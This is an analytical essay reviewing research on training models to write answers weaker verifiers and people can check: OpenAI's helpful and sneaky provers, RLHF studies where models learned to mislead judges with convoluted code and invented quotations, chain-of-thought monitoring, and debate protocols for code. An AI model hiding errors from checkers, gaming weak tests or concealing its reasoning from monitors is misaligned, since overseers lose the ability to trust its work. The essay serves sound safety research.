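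The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round and needed less time to reach a correct judgement. By the last round, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

The paper shows these results only as plots, so any figures are approximate. The summary chart's scale for human accuracy runs from 65% to 85%, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on "highly optimized" solutions as on "less optimized" ones. If "nearly twice" means at least 1.8 times, and both kinds of solution appear on that chart, people judged between 81% and 85% of the less optimised solutions correctly, and between 65% and 73% of the highly optimised ones. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even if the judgements were spread over ten models, each model would have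 about 1,600, giving a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, or somewhat more because each person made many of the judgements.

The rise in people's accuracy over the rounds was a return to the level of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. Each round's prover begins as a copy of that model, so the early helpful provers must have become less legible during reinforcement learning, while the last one didn't. Checkability training therefore preserved the starting model's legibility but didn't improve it.

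The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the correctness-only model's solutions as on those from the new method. OpenAI's statement compares more optimised solutions with less optimised ones and doesn't mention the new method. The ratio for the new method may well be similar, since the last helpful prover was about as legible as the starting model. But readers of the article could conclude that the method halves people's errors, when the study shows that it avoids an increase.

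The missing problems make the models harder to compare. As a model improves, it gets more of the easy problems right on every attempt. If the researchers dropped those problems for that model only, the remaining problems were harder, and that alone may have made the solutions harder for contractors to judge. This could explain part of the decline with correctness-only training. It can't explain the helpful prover's results. That model's accuracy also rose over the rounds, so contractors were, if anything, judging harder problems in later rounds, and they still did better.

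Comparing the two training methods at equal model accuracy would also be fairer. An earlier version of the correctness-only model might have been as accurate as the last helpful prover and still fairly legible. If so, the verifier would have added little. The contractors saw solutions from step 3,000, but the researchers don't discuss how these compare with solutions from an equally accurate helpful prover.

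### The pilot study

The wrong solutions in the main study contained unintentional errors, so the study didn't test whether people could catch deliberate deception. The only evidence on how well people judge the sneaky prover's solutions comes from the pilot, in which ten contractors had one minute per solution.

People judged a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. However, they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data.

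If the contractors improved with practice, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot than the figures suggest. If they instead became tired or careless, they may have missed more mistakes in later rounds even though the mistakes were no harder to find. The paper's abstract states without qualification that people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, while the warning about the pilot appears only in the body and the appendix.

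GPT-4's ratings also suggest that the flaws became more local, which makes the decline plausible. But the result is still weak evidence because it comes from ten people who saw everything in the same order.

The contractors in the pilot also judged solutions from three rounds of training on convincingness alone, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. Practice should have raised their accuracy over time, so the lack of improvement is some evidence that the solutions didn't become more legible. But fatigue or the small number of contractors could have hidden an improvement.

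Comparing this result with the main study can't establish that legibility depends on having separate helpful and sneaky roles, because the two studies used different people, time limits and ways of ordering the solutions. The human results for a verifier as large as the prover also come from the pilot, so the claim that people find those solutions hard to judge is uncertain too.

### From small verifiers to people

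Kirchner and colleagues conclude that solutions which are more legible to small verifiers are also more legible to people. This depends on several assumptions.

The two kinds of legibility rose together, but this was in a single training run with one size of verifier and only a few rounds. Many things that change steadily during training would show the same pattern.

The experiment's design supports the claim that the verifier caused the improvement in people's accuracy, because only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. Later rounds also lasted longer, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, because longer reinforcement learning made the model trained only for correctness less legible. A better prover also makes different mistakes, and it is harder to rule out that the remaining ones were easier to notice. People would then judge more accurately even if the correct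 solutions had become no clearer. Separate results for correct and incorrect solutions would help to test this, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

The argument also assumes that people and small models have trouble with the same things. The study's conditions may have made this more likely. A contractor with 45 seconds and no scratch paper reads the solution once and forms an impression, which is roughly what a small verifier does when it gives a score. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues on altered images that fool both computer vision systems and people with little time to look. Someone with ten minutes and a calculator could instead divide 1,150 by 400 and find the mistake in the paint problem, however the solution was worded.

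A longer time limit might therefore reduce or remove the benefit of legibility training. It might also increase the benefit, if small steps help most when someone has time to check each one. The researchers used a single time limit in the main study and didn't test experts or people with unlimited time.

The conclusion that matters most for safety also requires the result to extend to work that people couldn't do themselves. The contractors could presumably have solved most of these problems in a few minutes. Their disadvantage was a lack of time, whereas someone checking advanced mathematics may lack the knowledge to follow it at any speed. GSM8K solutions are also fairly standardised, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. And although the instructions said it wasn't necessary, contractors could work out the answer to an easy problem and compare it with the one given, which people can't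 do with a problem they are unable to solve.

Contractors also got no feedback, which helped keep practice from affecting the comparison. But people who use a model for months learn something about where it goes wrong. They might learn to cope with its odd writing, or they might come to trust it too much. Contractors also only had to click "true" or "false", so they could reject a wrong solution for a bad reason and still be counted as correct. A checker has to find the mistake to correct the solution or decide whether the mistake matters.

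Changing how the solutions are presented might help people more than changing the solutions themselves. Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to consultancy, in which a judge hears from one adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. They cite a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which human judges did better with a debate between two sides than with consultancy, and a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues, in which debates didn't help judges who had limited time. Neither of OpenAI's studies showed contractors a helpful and a sneaky solution side by side, though this would be simple to do.

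No one appears to have published a replication of the human test. Kim and Lee reproduced the training with open models but left human evaluation for future work. The evidence that solutions legible to weaker verifiers are also legible to people therefore comes from one group of contractors judging solutions from one company's models.

### Rewarding human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a more obvious approach, rewarding the solutions that people approve of, can make people worse at judging them. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually involves training a reward model to predict people's judgements and then training a language model to score highly with it.

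In one of their tasks, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the second task, a small coding model wrote Python programs. The researchers had found that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

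Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
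| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but the share of their outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The judges put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

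Training made the model's wrong programs less legible, with fewer separate functions and more complicated structures. The judges couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on running tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests but passed every test the judge wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the judge found the mistake because the layout was clearer.

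On the reading task, the trained model learned to support its wrong answers with more convincing evidence. In an argument about open-access journals, it invented quotations containing economic statistics, and the judge accepted the answer because of the statistics.

This looks like the reverse of OpenAI's result. The main difference may be how the researchers treated the checker, whether or not it stands in for a person. Two simple tests are a weak checker, much like a small verifier. But OpenAI kept retraining its verifier on the solutions that had fooled it, and its reward also depended on correctness. Wen and colleagues' model was checked with the same two tests throughout, and a wrong program that passed both received the same reward as a right one.

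They also tried rewarding only correctness, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted increased much less than with the approval-based rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure. On the programming task, people became more confident, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. This is some evidence against the claim that correctness-only training always makes a model's work harder to judge. A program has to run, which limits how strange it can become. The judges could also test the programs, while OpenAI's contractors had only the text.

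### How far the study can be trusted

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the training, based on Wen and colleagues' code. The code cut each passage to a small part of its length, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could not check which answers it supported. Neither the model nor its grader usually had enough information to determine the right answer, but the grader could still reward an argument that sounded good. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

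They then repeated the reading experiment using the general reward model, a newer Llama model, and the full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and accuracy no longer fell as the score rose. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not explain all of the original result.

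The programming experiment had milder flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues therefore expect the programming results to be inflated too, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information deliberately, because people often can't check a long source in the time they have. That is true of many real judges, but the paper doesn't mention that the reward model had no access to the passage, and it presents the training as standard practice.

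Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their criticism doesn't affect its basic finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. They question whether ordinary training would produce models like these. The study is better evidence of what happens when a checker can't tell right outputs from wrong ones than of what ordinary training does. Legibility training carries the same risk if the verifier is too weak for the problems.

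*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that higher approval doesn't always mean higher accuracy. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. This experiment measured what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether people became worse at catching mistakes.

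### The sneaky prover as a risk and a tool

Checkability training requires a model that is good at hiding mistakes, and the developer still has that model when training ends. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network, so anyone who can change the helpful prover's instructions could add the paragraph about "dishonest mode" and get the sneaky one.

A developer could reduce this risk by training the two provers as separate networks and keeping the sneaky one private. The developer could also train a new model on the helpful prover's solutions and release that model, which would never have been trained to deceive. The paper tests neither option. The danger is small for grade-school mathematics, where a wrong answer about the price of paint can do little harm. It would be greater for a model trained in the same way to write code, because a mistake that a reviewer misses could become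 a security flaw.

Training a model in the helpful role may also carry a risk. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could encourage it to hide its intentions. A model that has learned what satisfies a checker could make a bad plan look acceptable, even if nobody asks it to be sneaky.

The same skill could help train critics to find errors. Critics need examples of wrong solutions that are hard to recognise as wrong, and having people write them is slow and expensive. The sneaky prover could act as a "tampering model" and generate them automatically.

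However, checking the final answer doesn't show where the mistake is. To train a critic to find it, someone would have to mark the faulty step or compare the solution with a correct one that takes the same approach. It might be better to give the sneaky prover a correct solution and have it change one step, so that the location of the mistake is known.

A critic trained on deliberate mistakes might also miss accidental ones. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A probe like theirs had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when the programs came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which was not deliberately trained to deceive.

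This may be less of a problem for critics. A probe of this kind may depend on signs that a model is acting deceptively, which an honest mistake may not produce. A critic reads the solution itself, so it can catch a wrong calculation whether or not the model intended it. But the sneaky prover's later solutions tend to contain a single error in otherwise correct work, while a model facing a problem that is too hard for it may misunderstand the whole problem. Training a critic on the sneaky prover's solutions and testing it on the helpful prover's honest mistakes would show how much of the skill carries over.

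## The cost in accuracy, and training a separate model to explain

Checkability training kept the helpful prover's solutions legible, but by Kim and Lee's reading, the prover solved only about 60% of problems, while the correctness-only model solved 80%. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training did, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

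Kirchner and colleagues credit the idea to an earlier blog post by their co-author Jan Leike, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The post discusses alignment taxes in general, meaning any extra burden of aligning an AI system, and divides them into lost performance, development costs and delays before release. It doesn't use the phrase "legibility tax", but that tax belongs in the first category.

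Leike suggests measuring such a loss by the extra computing power a model needs to make up for it. If an aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%. He calls writing four answers on 10% of tasks a 40% tax. A reader of Leike's post on LessWrong pointed out that this takes 4 × 10% + 90% = 130% of the original computing power, so the tax is 30%.

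Kirchner and colleagues give the legibility tax only as a difference in accuracy, but it can be roughly converted into extra attempts. If a model's attempts at a problem were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, two attempts would include at least one right answer 84% of the time. With a perfect verifier to choose between them, a tax of 100% (two attempts instead of one) would be enough to match the 80% model. The real figure is probably higher, because the verifier makes mistakes and a model often fails repeatedly on the same problems.

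The acceptable tax depends on the use. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be too high in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch to another company's model. For alignment research, he thinks a model that needs ten or even a hundred times as much computing power could be acceptable, because it isn't competing for customers.

### When a less accurate model leaves fewer errors

A less accurate model can still be safer if people catch a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose someone checks 100 answers from each model and uses the ones that look right. The legible model gets 40 wrong and the correctness-only model gets 20 wrong. The person will accept fewer wrong answers from the legible model only if they are more than twice as likely to miss a wrong answer from the correctness-only model.

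The table assumes error rates of 30% and 16%, which fit the results of OpenAI's human test, and assumes that people misjudge right and wrong answers equally often. The last row shows a model that is as accurate as the correctness-only model and as legible as the helpful prover.

| Model | Right answers out of 100 | Checker's error rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
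| Correctness-only | 80 | 30% | 56.0 | 6.0 |
| Legible, with the tax | 60 | 16% | 50.4 | 6.4 |
| Legible, without the tax | 80 | 16% | 67.2 | 3.2 |

With these numbers, the person accepts slightly fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones from the legible model. A small change would reverse the result. If people missed 35% of the correctness-only model's wrong answers, they would accept 7 of them. That rate is plausible, because people's judgement declined most on the problems that model often got wrong, and those problems produce most of its wrong answers.

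So the 2024 experiment doesn't establish that a user would be better off with the legible model, even though its solutions are easier to judge. The benefit would be much clearer if legibility training didn't reduce accuracy, because accepted errors would fall by almost half and the user would accept more right answers.

### Possible causes of the tax

The helpful prover has to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text, and these two jobs can conflict. A model may find an answer by trying several approaches and correcting itself, but a weak verifier may give a low score to a solution that includes a failed attempt. Training would then discourage the trial and error that leads to right answers. Kirchner and colleagues accept that this may have limited their prover. They say their estimate of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic" and think that legibility might reduce accuracy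 by less than they estimated, or not at all.

One remedy is to let the model reason privately before it writes the solution. Kim and Lee suggest that the lack of such reasoning may have been another main cause of the tax. With a private scratchpad, the model could make any number of false starts, and the verifier would read only the finished proof. But training would still adjust a single set of weights for two purposes, so this might remove only part of the tax.

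Many newer models reason at length before they write an answer. The 2024 provers didn't, so the accuracy they lost in legibility training may be a poor guide to how much a current model would lose.

Sharing weights with the sneaky prover may also have lowered the helpful prover's accuracy. Some of the gap may reflect unfinished training, since the helpful prover was still improving from round to round and more rounds might have helped. But rounds of a fixed length gave similar results, which suggests that stopping rounds early isn't the whole explanation.

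### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed avoiding the conflict by training one model to find answers and a second to turn its working into a legible justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. Their solver learns only to get right answers, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a weak verifier can check.

This required a new definition of completeness. In OpenAI's version, the helpful prover must solve every problem, so a model that gets even one problem wrong isn't complete, however easy its other solutions are to check. Kim and Lee drop that requirement. Write a for the solver's solution to problem x, and τ(a) for the translation. With c for correctness and v for the verifier score, as before, their two conditions are

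$$\text{Completeness:}\quad v(x,\tau(a)) = 1 \text{ whenever } c(x,\tau(a)) = 1, \text{ for every } x$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad v(x,z) = 0 \text{ whenever } c(x,z) = 0, \text{ for every } x \text{ and every text } z$$

A system that solves only half its problems can now be complete, if the verifier accepts all its correct answers. Soundness covers every possible text, not only what similar models might write, so it is stricter than OpenAI's definition and even harder to achieve in practice.

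A third condition, faithfulness, requires the translation to end with the same answer as the solver's solution, even when that answer is wrong. If the solver's answer is 126 and the right answer is 168, a faithful translation ends with 126.

The translator has two roles, as OpenAI's prover does. The faithful translator tries to convince the verifier of the solver's answer. The sneaky translator sees the solver's solution and the right answer, and tries to convince the verifier of any other answer. It can borrow the solver's reasoning or invent its own. Training goes as follows:

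1. Train the solver on 8,000 problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Freeze it, and have it write 16 solutions to each of these problems and to each of another 8,000 reserved for the verifier.
2. Have an untrained translator rewrite the solutions to the verifier's problems in both roles, and train a verifier to tell which translations have the right answer.
3. Freeze the verifier and train a fresh translator on the solver's solutions to the first 8,000 problems, rewarding it in each role for convincing translations.
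4. Stop if the sneaky translator's average score overtakes the faithful translator's average on right solver answers. Add the new translations to the verifier's data, train a fresh verifier, and repeat. Kim and Lee did this for eight rounds.

Each round counts twice as much as the one before in the verifier's data, while OpenAI weighted all rounds equally. With four rounds of translations, the latest makes up just over half the mix (8/15). This keeps the verifier up to date with the newest tricks, but may also make it easier for old ones to work again.

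Kim and Lee prove that a faithful translator and a verifier meet all three conditions exactly when they belong to an equilibrium that the verifier leads. The proof follows OpenAI's Theorem 1 but adds the case where the solver is wrong, in which the faithful and sneaky translators both argue for wrong answers. A sound verifier scores all such arguments at zero, so neither translator can gain by changing its text. The faithful translator could raise its verifier score by switching to the right answer, but it would no longer fit its role and would receive less reward.

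At such an equilibrium, the verifier accepts a faithful translation exactly when the solver is right. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the solver is accurate, because a solver that is always wrong could also be part of an equilibrium, in which the verifier rejects all its answers.

### The reward for explaining a wrong answer

The practical reward differs from the one in the theorem. For each solver solution, the translator writes four translations in one role. The training program takes the verifier's scores, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a normalised score v′. The reward is

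$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the translation doesn't fit its role, or if } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if it fits, } v' > 0, \text{ and it is sneaky or the solver is right} \\ -v' & \text{if it fits, } v' > 0, \text{ and it is faithful to a wrong solver answer} \end{cases}$$

The minus sign in the last line is presumably meant to discourage convincing explanations of wrong answers. To see whether it does, suppose the solver is wrong and the translator writes four faithful translations with verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 1.12. Training makes a translation more likely if its reward is above the average of the other three.

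| Translation | Verifier score | Normalised score | Reward | Average reward of the other three | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.34 | −1.34 | −1.48 | Slightly more likely |
| B | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.78 | Much more likely |
| C | 0 | −0.45 | −2 | −1.26 | Less likely |
| D | −1 | −1.34 | −2 | −1.26 | Less likely |

Both convincing translations score better than both unconvincing ones, as will always happen with four samples. A normalised score is highest when three translations tie and the fourth scores above them, which gives it √3, or about 1.73. The most convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore gets at least −1.73, while an unconvincing one gets −2. A convincing translation could do worse only with six or more samples, where the maximum is at least √5, or about 2.24.

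The minus sign does make B, which is only mildly convincing, the best of the four, but the translator still learns to make wrong answers look better than average. It also gets −2 if it corrects the solver's wrong answer, because that translation isn't faithful.

In theory this is harmless. The theorem requires the reward to rise with the verifier score even when the solver is wrong, and relies on the verifier to reject the result. The minus sign breaks that condition, since A should earn more than B. In practice the verifier isn't perfect, so a translator doing what its training rewarded may give a reader a well-presented argument for a wrong answer.

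### Did the tax disappear?

Kim and Lee tested their models on 1,024 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Out of 1,024 answers, about one fewer was correct after translation. The faithful translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers. By this measure, the loss in accuracy has almost disappeared.

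However, the translator can keep the solver's accuracy by copying a number, because its instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. The hard part is making the solution easier to check, and there is little evidence of that. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee also observe that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not have people judge the translations.

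One of their examples suggests that a shorter solution isn't always more legible. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lent in total. The trained solver works out that the second day's figure is 126, adds 42 and gets 168. Before training, the faithful translator repeats this in five long-winded steps. After eight rounds, it gives 42 for the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition.

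The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps, then gives 126 as the answer. Because the working is almost identical, a checker can tell which solution is right only by noticing that the problem asks for a total and doing the sum. Kim and Lee present the shorter version as an improvement because it gets straight to the point, but for a checker it is worse than the solver's original in the one place where the two answers differ. This is only one example, and a test with human readers could have shown whether it was typical.

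The sneaky translator did become subtler with training. In its solution from before training, it added the first day's books twice to get 210, then wrote, "I'm sure the verifier will be absolutely convinced!"

The low score for the ordinary game is also hard to interpret. In OpenAI's experiment, the legible model kept about half the gain from correctness-only training. In Kim and Lee's version it kept only about a quarter (12.7 points out of 47.4), so their comparison probably overstates the loss in accuracy. Their baseline ran for four rounds instead of eight, and its prover had to learn both to solve problems and to convince a verifier within a single round, whereas the translator started with answers from a solver that was already trained.

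The weak starting model may have made this worse. Its accuracy was 9.6%, so at least two thirds of its batches of four would contain no right answer at the start of training. In those batches, the solver gets 0 for all four attempts, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. The ordinary helpful prover still gets different rewards for different wrong solutions, depending on how the verifier scores them. Much of its early training may therefore have reinforced differences that had nothing to do with getting the answer right.

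A fairer baseline would start the ordinary prover from the trained solver, or let it reason privately before writing its proof. If the prover kept most of its accuracy, a separate translator might be unnecessary. Kim and Lee's system separates the text that finds the answer from the text that proves it, uses different weights for each, and trains the solver separately. Because it makes all three changes at once, the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

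Another limitation is that the solver and translator are both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the problems are grade-school arithmetic. The translator can probably follow the working of a solver its own size. It might not be able to follow the working of a much stronger solver, and would then have to invent an argument or produce one it didn't understand.

Translation also requires more computing power, roughly twice as much per answer if the translation is about as long as the original solution and the two models are the same size. In Leike's terms, that is a tax of about 100%, plus the development cost of training several rounds of verifiers and translators. But users who don't need to check an answer can skip the translation, whereas a model with the ordinary legibility tax is less accurate for everyone.

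### Training the reasoning or training the proof

Kim and Lee count a translation as "faithful" whenever its final answer matches the solver's. They instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't check whether it does, so a translation can prove that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it.

This matters most when people want to know what a model is trying to do. If a solver passed a programming task by exploiting a flaw in the tests, a translator's description could make the program look like an honest solution, so the solver's own reasoning would be better evidence.

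One reason to train a separate proof and leave the reasoning alone is that the reasoning may reveal misbehavior. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that when training rewards only outcomes, nothing directly rewards the reasoning for looking good, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models that misbehave often write phrases such as "Let's hack". If training also rewards the reasoning for its appearance, the model may stop writing such things down but still misbehave. Kirchner and colleagues have the same worry about their own method.

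OpenAI now has a policy against grading reasoning models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), an automated system found that the company had accidentally graded them for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy. This is mild evidence that limited grading of this kind does little damage. Checkability training would apply far more pressure, because the verifier's score is a main part of the reward and the verifier keeps changing in response to the model. The policy would rule out using the 2024 method on a model's private reasoning, but not on its answers to users.

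Hiding a model's reasoning from the verifier may not completely protect that reasoning from the effects of training. Korbak and colleagues note that a model usually writes its reasoning and its final output with some of the same weights, so training the output to look good can also change the reasoning. A single model with a private scratchpad would have this problem. Kim and Lee's design avoids it by freezing the solver's weights before training the translator. This may be a stronger argument for a separate translator than the accuracy results are.

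However, a solver trained only for right answers can start to write in ways that neither a monitor nor a translator can follow. A light reward for readability might help. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes testing a reward for keeping to one language on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more during training, but with it the language stayed consistent. Results were comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The loss in accuracy was small, but the reward covered only language consistency, and a solution written entirely in English can still be wrong or impossible to check.

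Korbak and colleagues think process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps, might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. If it greatly improved a model's alignment and made its reasoning only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer might reasonably use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, leaves this option open too in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The brief also suggests that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability if the change would make the reasoning much less legible, which would mean deliberately accepting a small legibility tax.

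With a separate translator, a developer can keep both the solver's reasoning for monitors and the translation for people who need to check the answer. The developer could also reward the translator for following the solver's steps, so that the proof gave some idea of how the solver worked. But that reward would penalise the translator for replacing a flawed step with a sound one, even when the final answer was right and the new step made the proof valid.

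## Code, and checkers that are fixed programs

OpenAI's 2024 training used grade-school math problems, where each answer is a single number. Code is a harder test because a program can work on a thousand inputs and fail on the next. Hammond and Adam-Day tried their interactive protocols, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, on Python programs as well as their network puzzle.

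### Questioning a stronger model about a program

Hammond and Adam-Day started from APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases and solutions written by people. For each problem, they took a correct solution and had GPT-4o-mini add a subtle bug, then made sure the altered program was still valid Python and failed at least one test. This gave them 4,877 problems, each with one correct and one buggy program. The typical bug took seven single-character edits. In one example, a 4 became a 5 in the condition that resets a counter.

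GPT-4o-mini also served as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program did what the problem asked. The larger GPT-4o served as the provers. The researchers trained both models by expert iteration, which means they had each model attempt its task, kept the conversations that earned it a reward, and fine-tuned it to imitate those conversations. They did this for eight rounds, starting from the original models each time, as OpenAI had.

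In the single-message protocol, one prover argues for accepting the program, and the verifier then decides. In debate, two provers argue for opposite verdicts. In nip, the verifier asks one prover a series of questions, and the prover argues for acceptance whether or not the program works. A variant called mnip gives the verifier two such provers, which can't communicate with each other.

Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone, with nip and mnip gaining the most, around 11%. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer of these than the solo verifier, and mnip had the fewest.

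Nip and mnip rejected fewer correct programs than the other protocols did. Debate and the solo verifier had high precision relative to their recall, meaning that the programs they accepted were usually correct, but they also rejected many correct ones. So at least part of nip and mnip's advantage came from accepting good code, which matters less for safety than catching bad code.

### Why the verifier learned to say no

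The solo verifier and the debate verifier rejected too many programs from the start, and training made this worse. Suppose a verifier sees 50 correct and 50 buggy programs, accepts 20 of the correct ones and rejects 45 of the buggy ones. Expert iteration keeps only the conversations that ended in the right verdict, so the training data contains 45 rejections and 20 acceptances. A verifier trained on this data does best by rejecting any program it is unsure about.

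Debate is also biased toward the prover arguing for rejection, which needs to point to only one bad line, while its opponent has to defend every line.

To fix this, the researchers used what they call "stabilised" expert iteration. They kept some conversations regardless of the verifier's verdict and replaced that verdict with the correct one. They did this for 80% of the conversations at first and steadily reduced the share to zero. This largely removed the collapse towards rejection. Every protocol improved on the cases it had always got wrong, and debate did particularly well.

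But the solo verifier also became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of each interactive protocol rose or fell only slightly. So the original 11% gain came partly from training the solo verifier badly.

Some of the gain also came without training. Before any fine-tuning, the verifier did better at every level of difficulty when it could question the prover.

The provers defended programs that people had written and GPT-4o-mini had sometimes altered. They wrote no code themselves, so the experiment can't show whether training made code more legible, or whether it would make a prover's own code worse, which would be the legibility tax for programming. Nobody tested whether the provers' answers helped people, and one conversation from after training gives reason to doubt that they would. The verifier asks how a program that looks for the largest product handles negative numbers,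 and the prover replies that the program considers all possibilities. The verifier accepts after four answers of roughly this kind, but a human reviewer would still have to read the code.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a related problem on code and logic tasks, where debate helped a weak judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. The judge seems to have been trusting a better-informed critic more than checking the work, which would fail if the critic were dishonest.

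### Training models to write checkable code

The most direct experiment would reward a model for writing working programs that a weaker model can tell apart from subtly broken ones. No one appears to have published this experiment, though several projects come close.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) rewards a model for code quality as well as correctness. An automatic analyser supplies the quality score, and each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1:

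$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

This rule counts the quality score in full even when a program fails every test. A properly formatted program that fails them all but gets full marks for quality earns 0.7, while one that passes them all with a quality score of 0.2 earns only 0.6.

An analyser's score is also a poor substitute for a reader's judgement. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted. Kadam then retested ten techniques, including one that repeatedly gave each model an analyser's warnings to fix. This reduced the number of warnings, but a separate judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

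Other researchers train the checker instead of the programmer. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model examines a program, runs its own tests, and submits a verdict with a diagnosis. If it thinks the program gives wrong answers, it must also supply an input that exposes the fault. That makes a rejection much easier to check, because anyone who knows the right output can run the program on that input. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) does not retrain the coding agent but, after the agent has finished, assembles evidence for a weak reviewer to check mechanically. It borrows from proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which untrusted software comes with a certificate that a machine can check.

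A checker can reject a program that fails a single test, but it needs a proof, not just passed tests, to accept one safely. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers, with a single test that checks whether it returns true for 3. A program that returns true for 3 and false for every other number passes. More tests would catch that program, but no finite set of tests covers every whole number.

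### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

When the verifier is a neural network, researchers can only look for its weaknesses by attacking it. They can instead write a verifier by hand and prove that it is sound. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to convince such a verifier and call the results self-proving models.

Their example task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the model sends two whole numbers, 1 and −1, as proof. The verifier calculates 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model had claimed 51, the verifier would have rejected any proof, because 51 doesn't divide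 212.

For 46 and 39, the greatest common divisor is 1 and the proof is −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = −506 + 507 = 1. These numbers are harder to find than 1 and −1, but checking them takes the same few operations.

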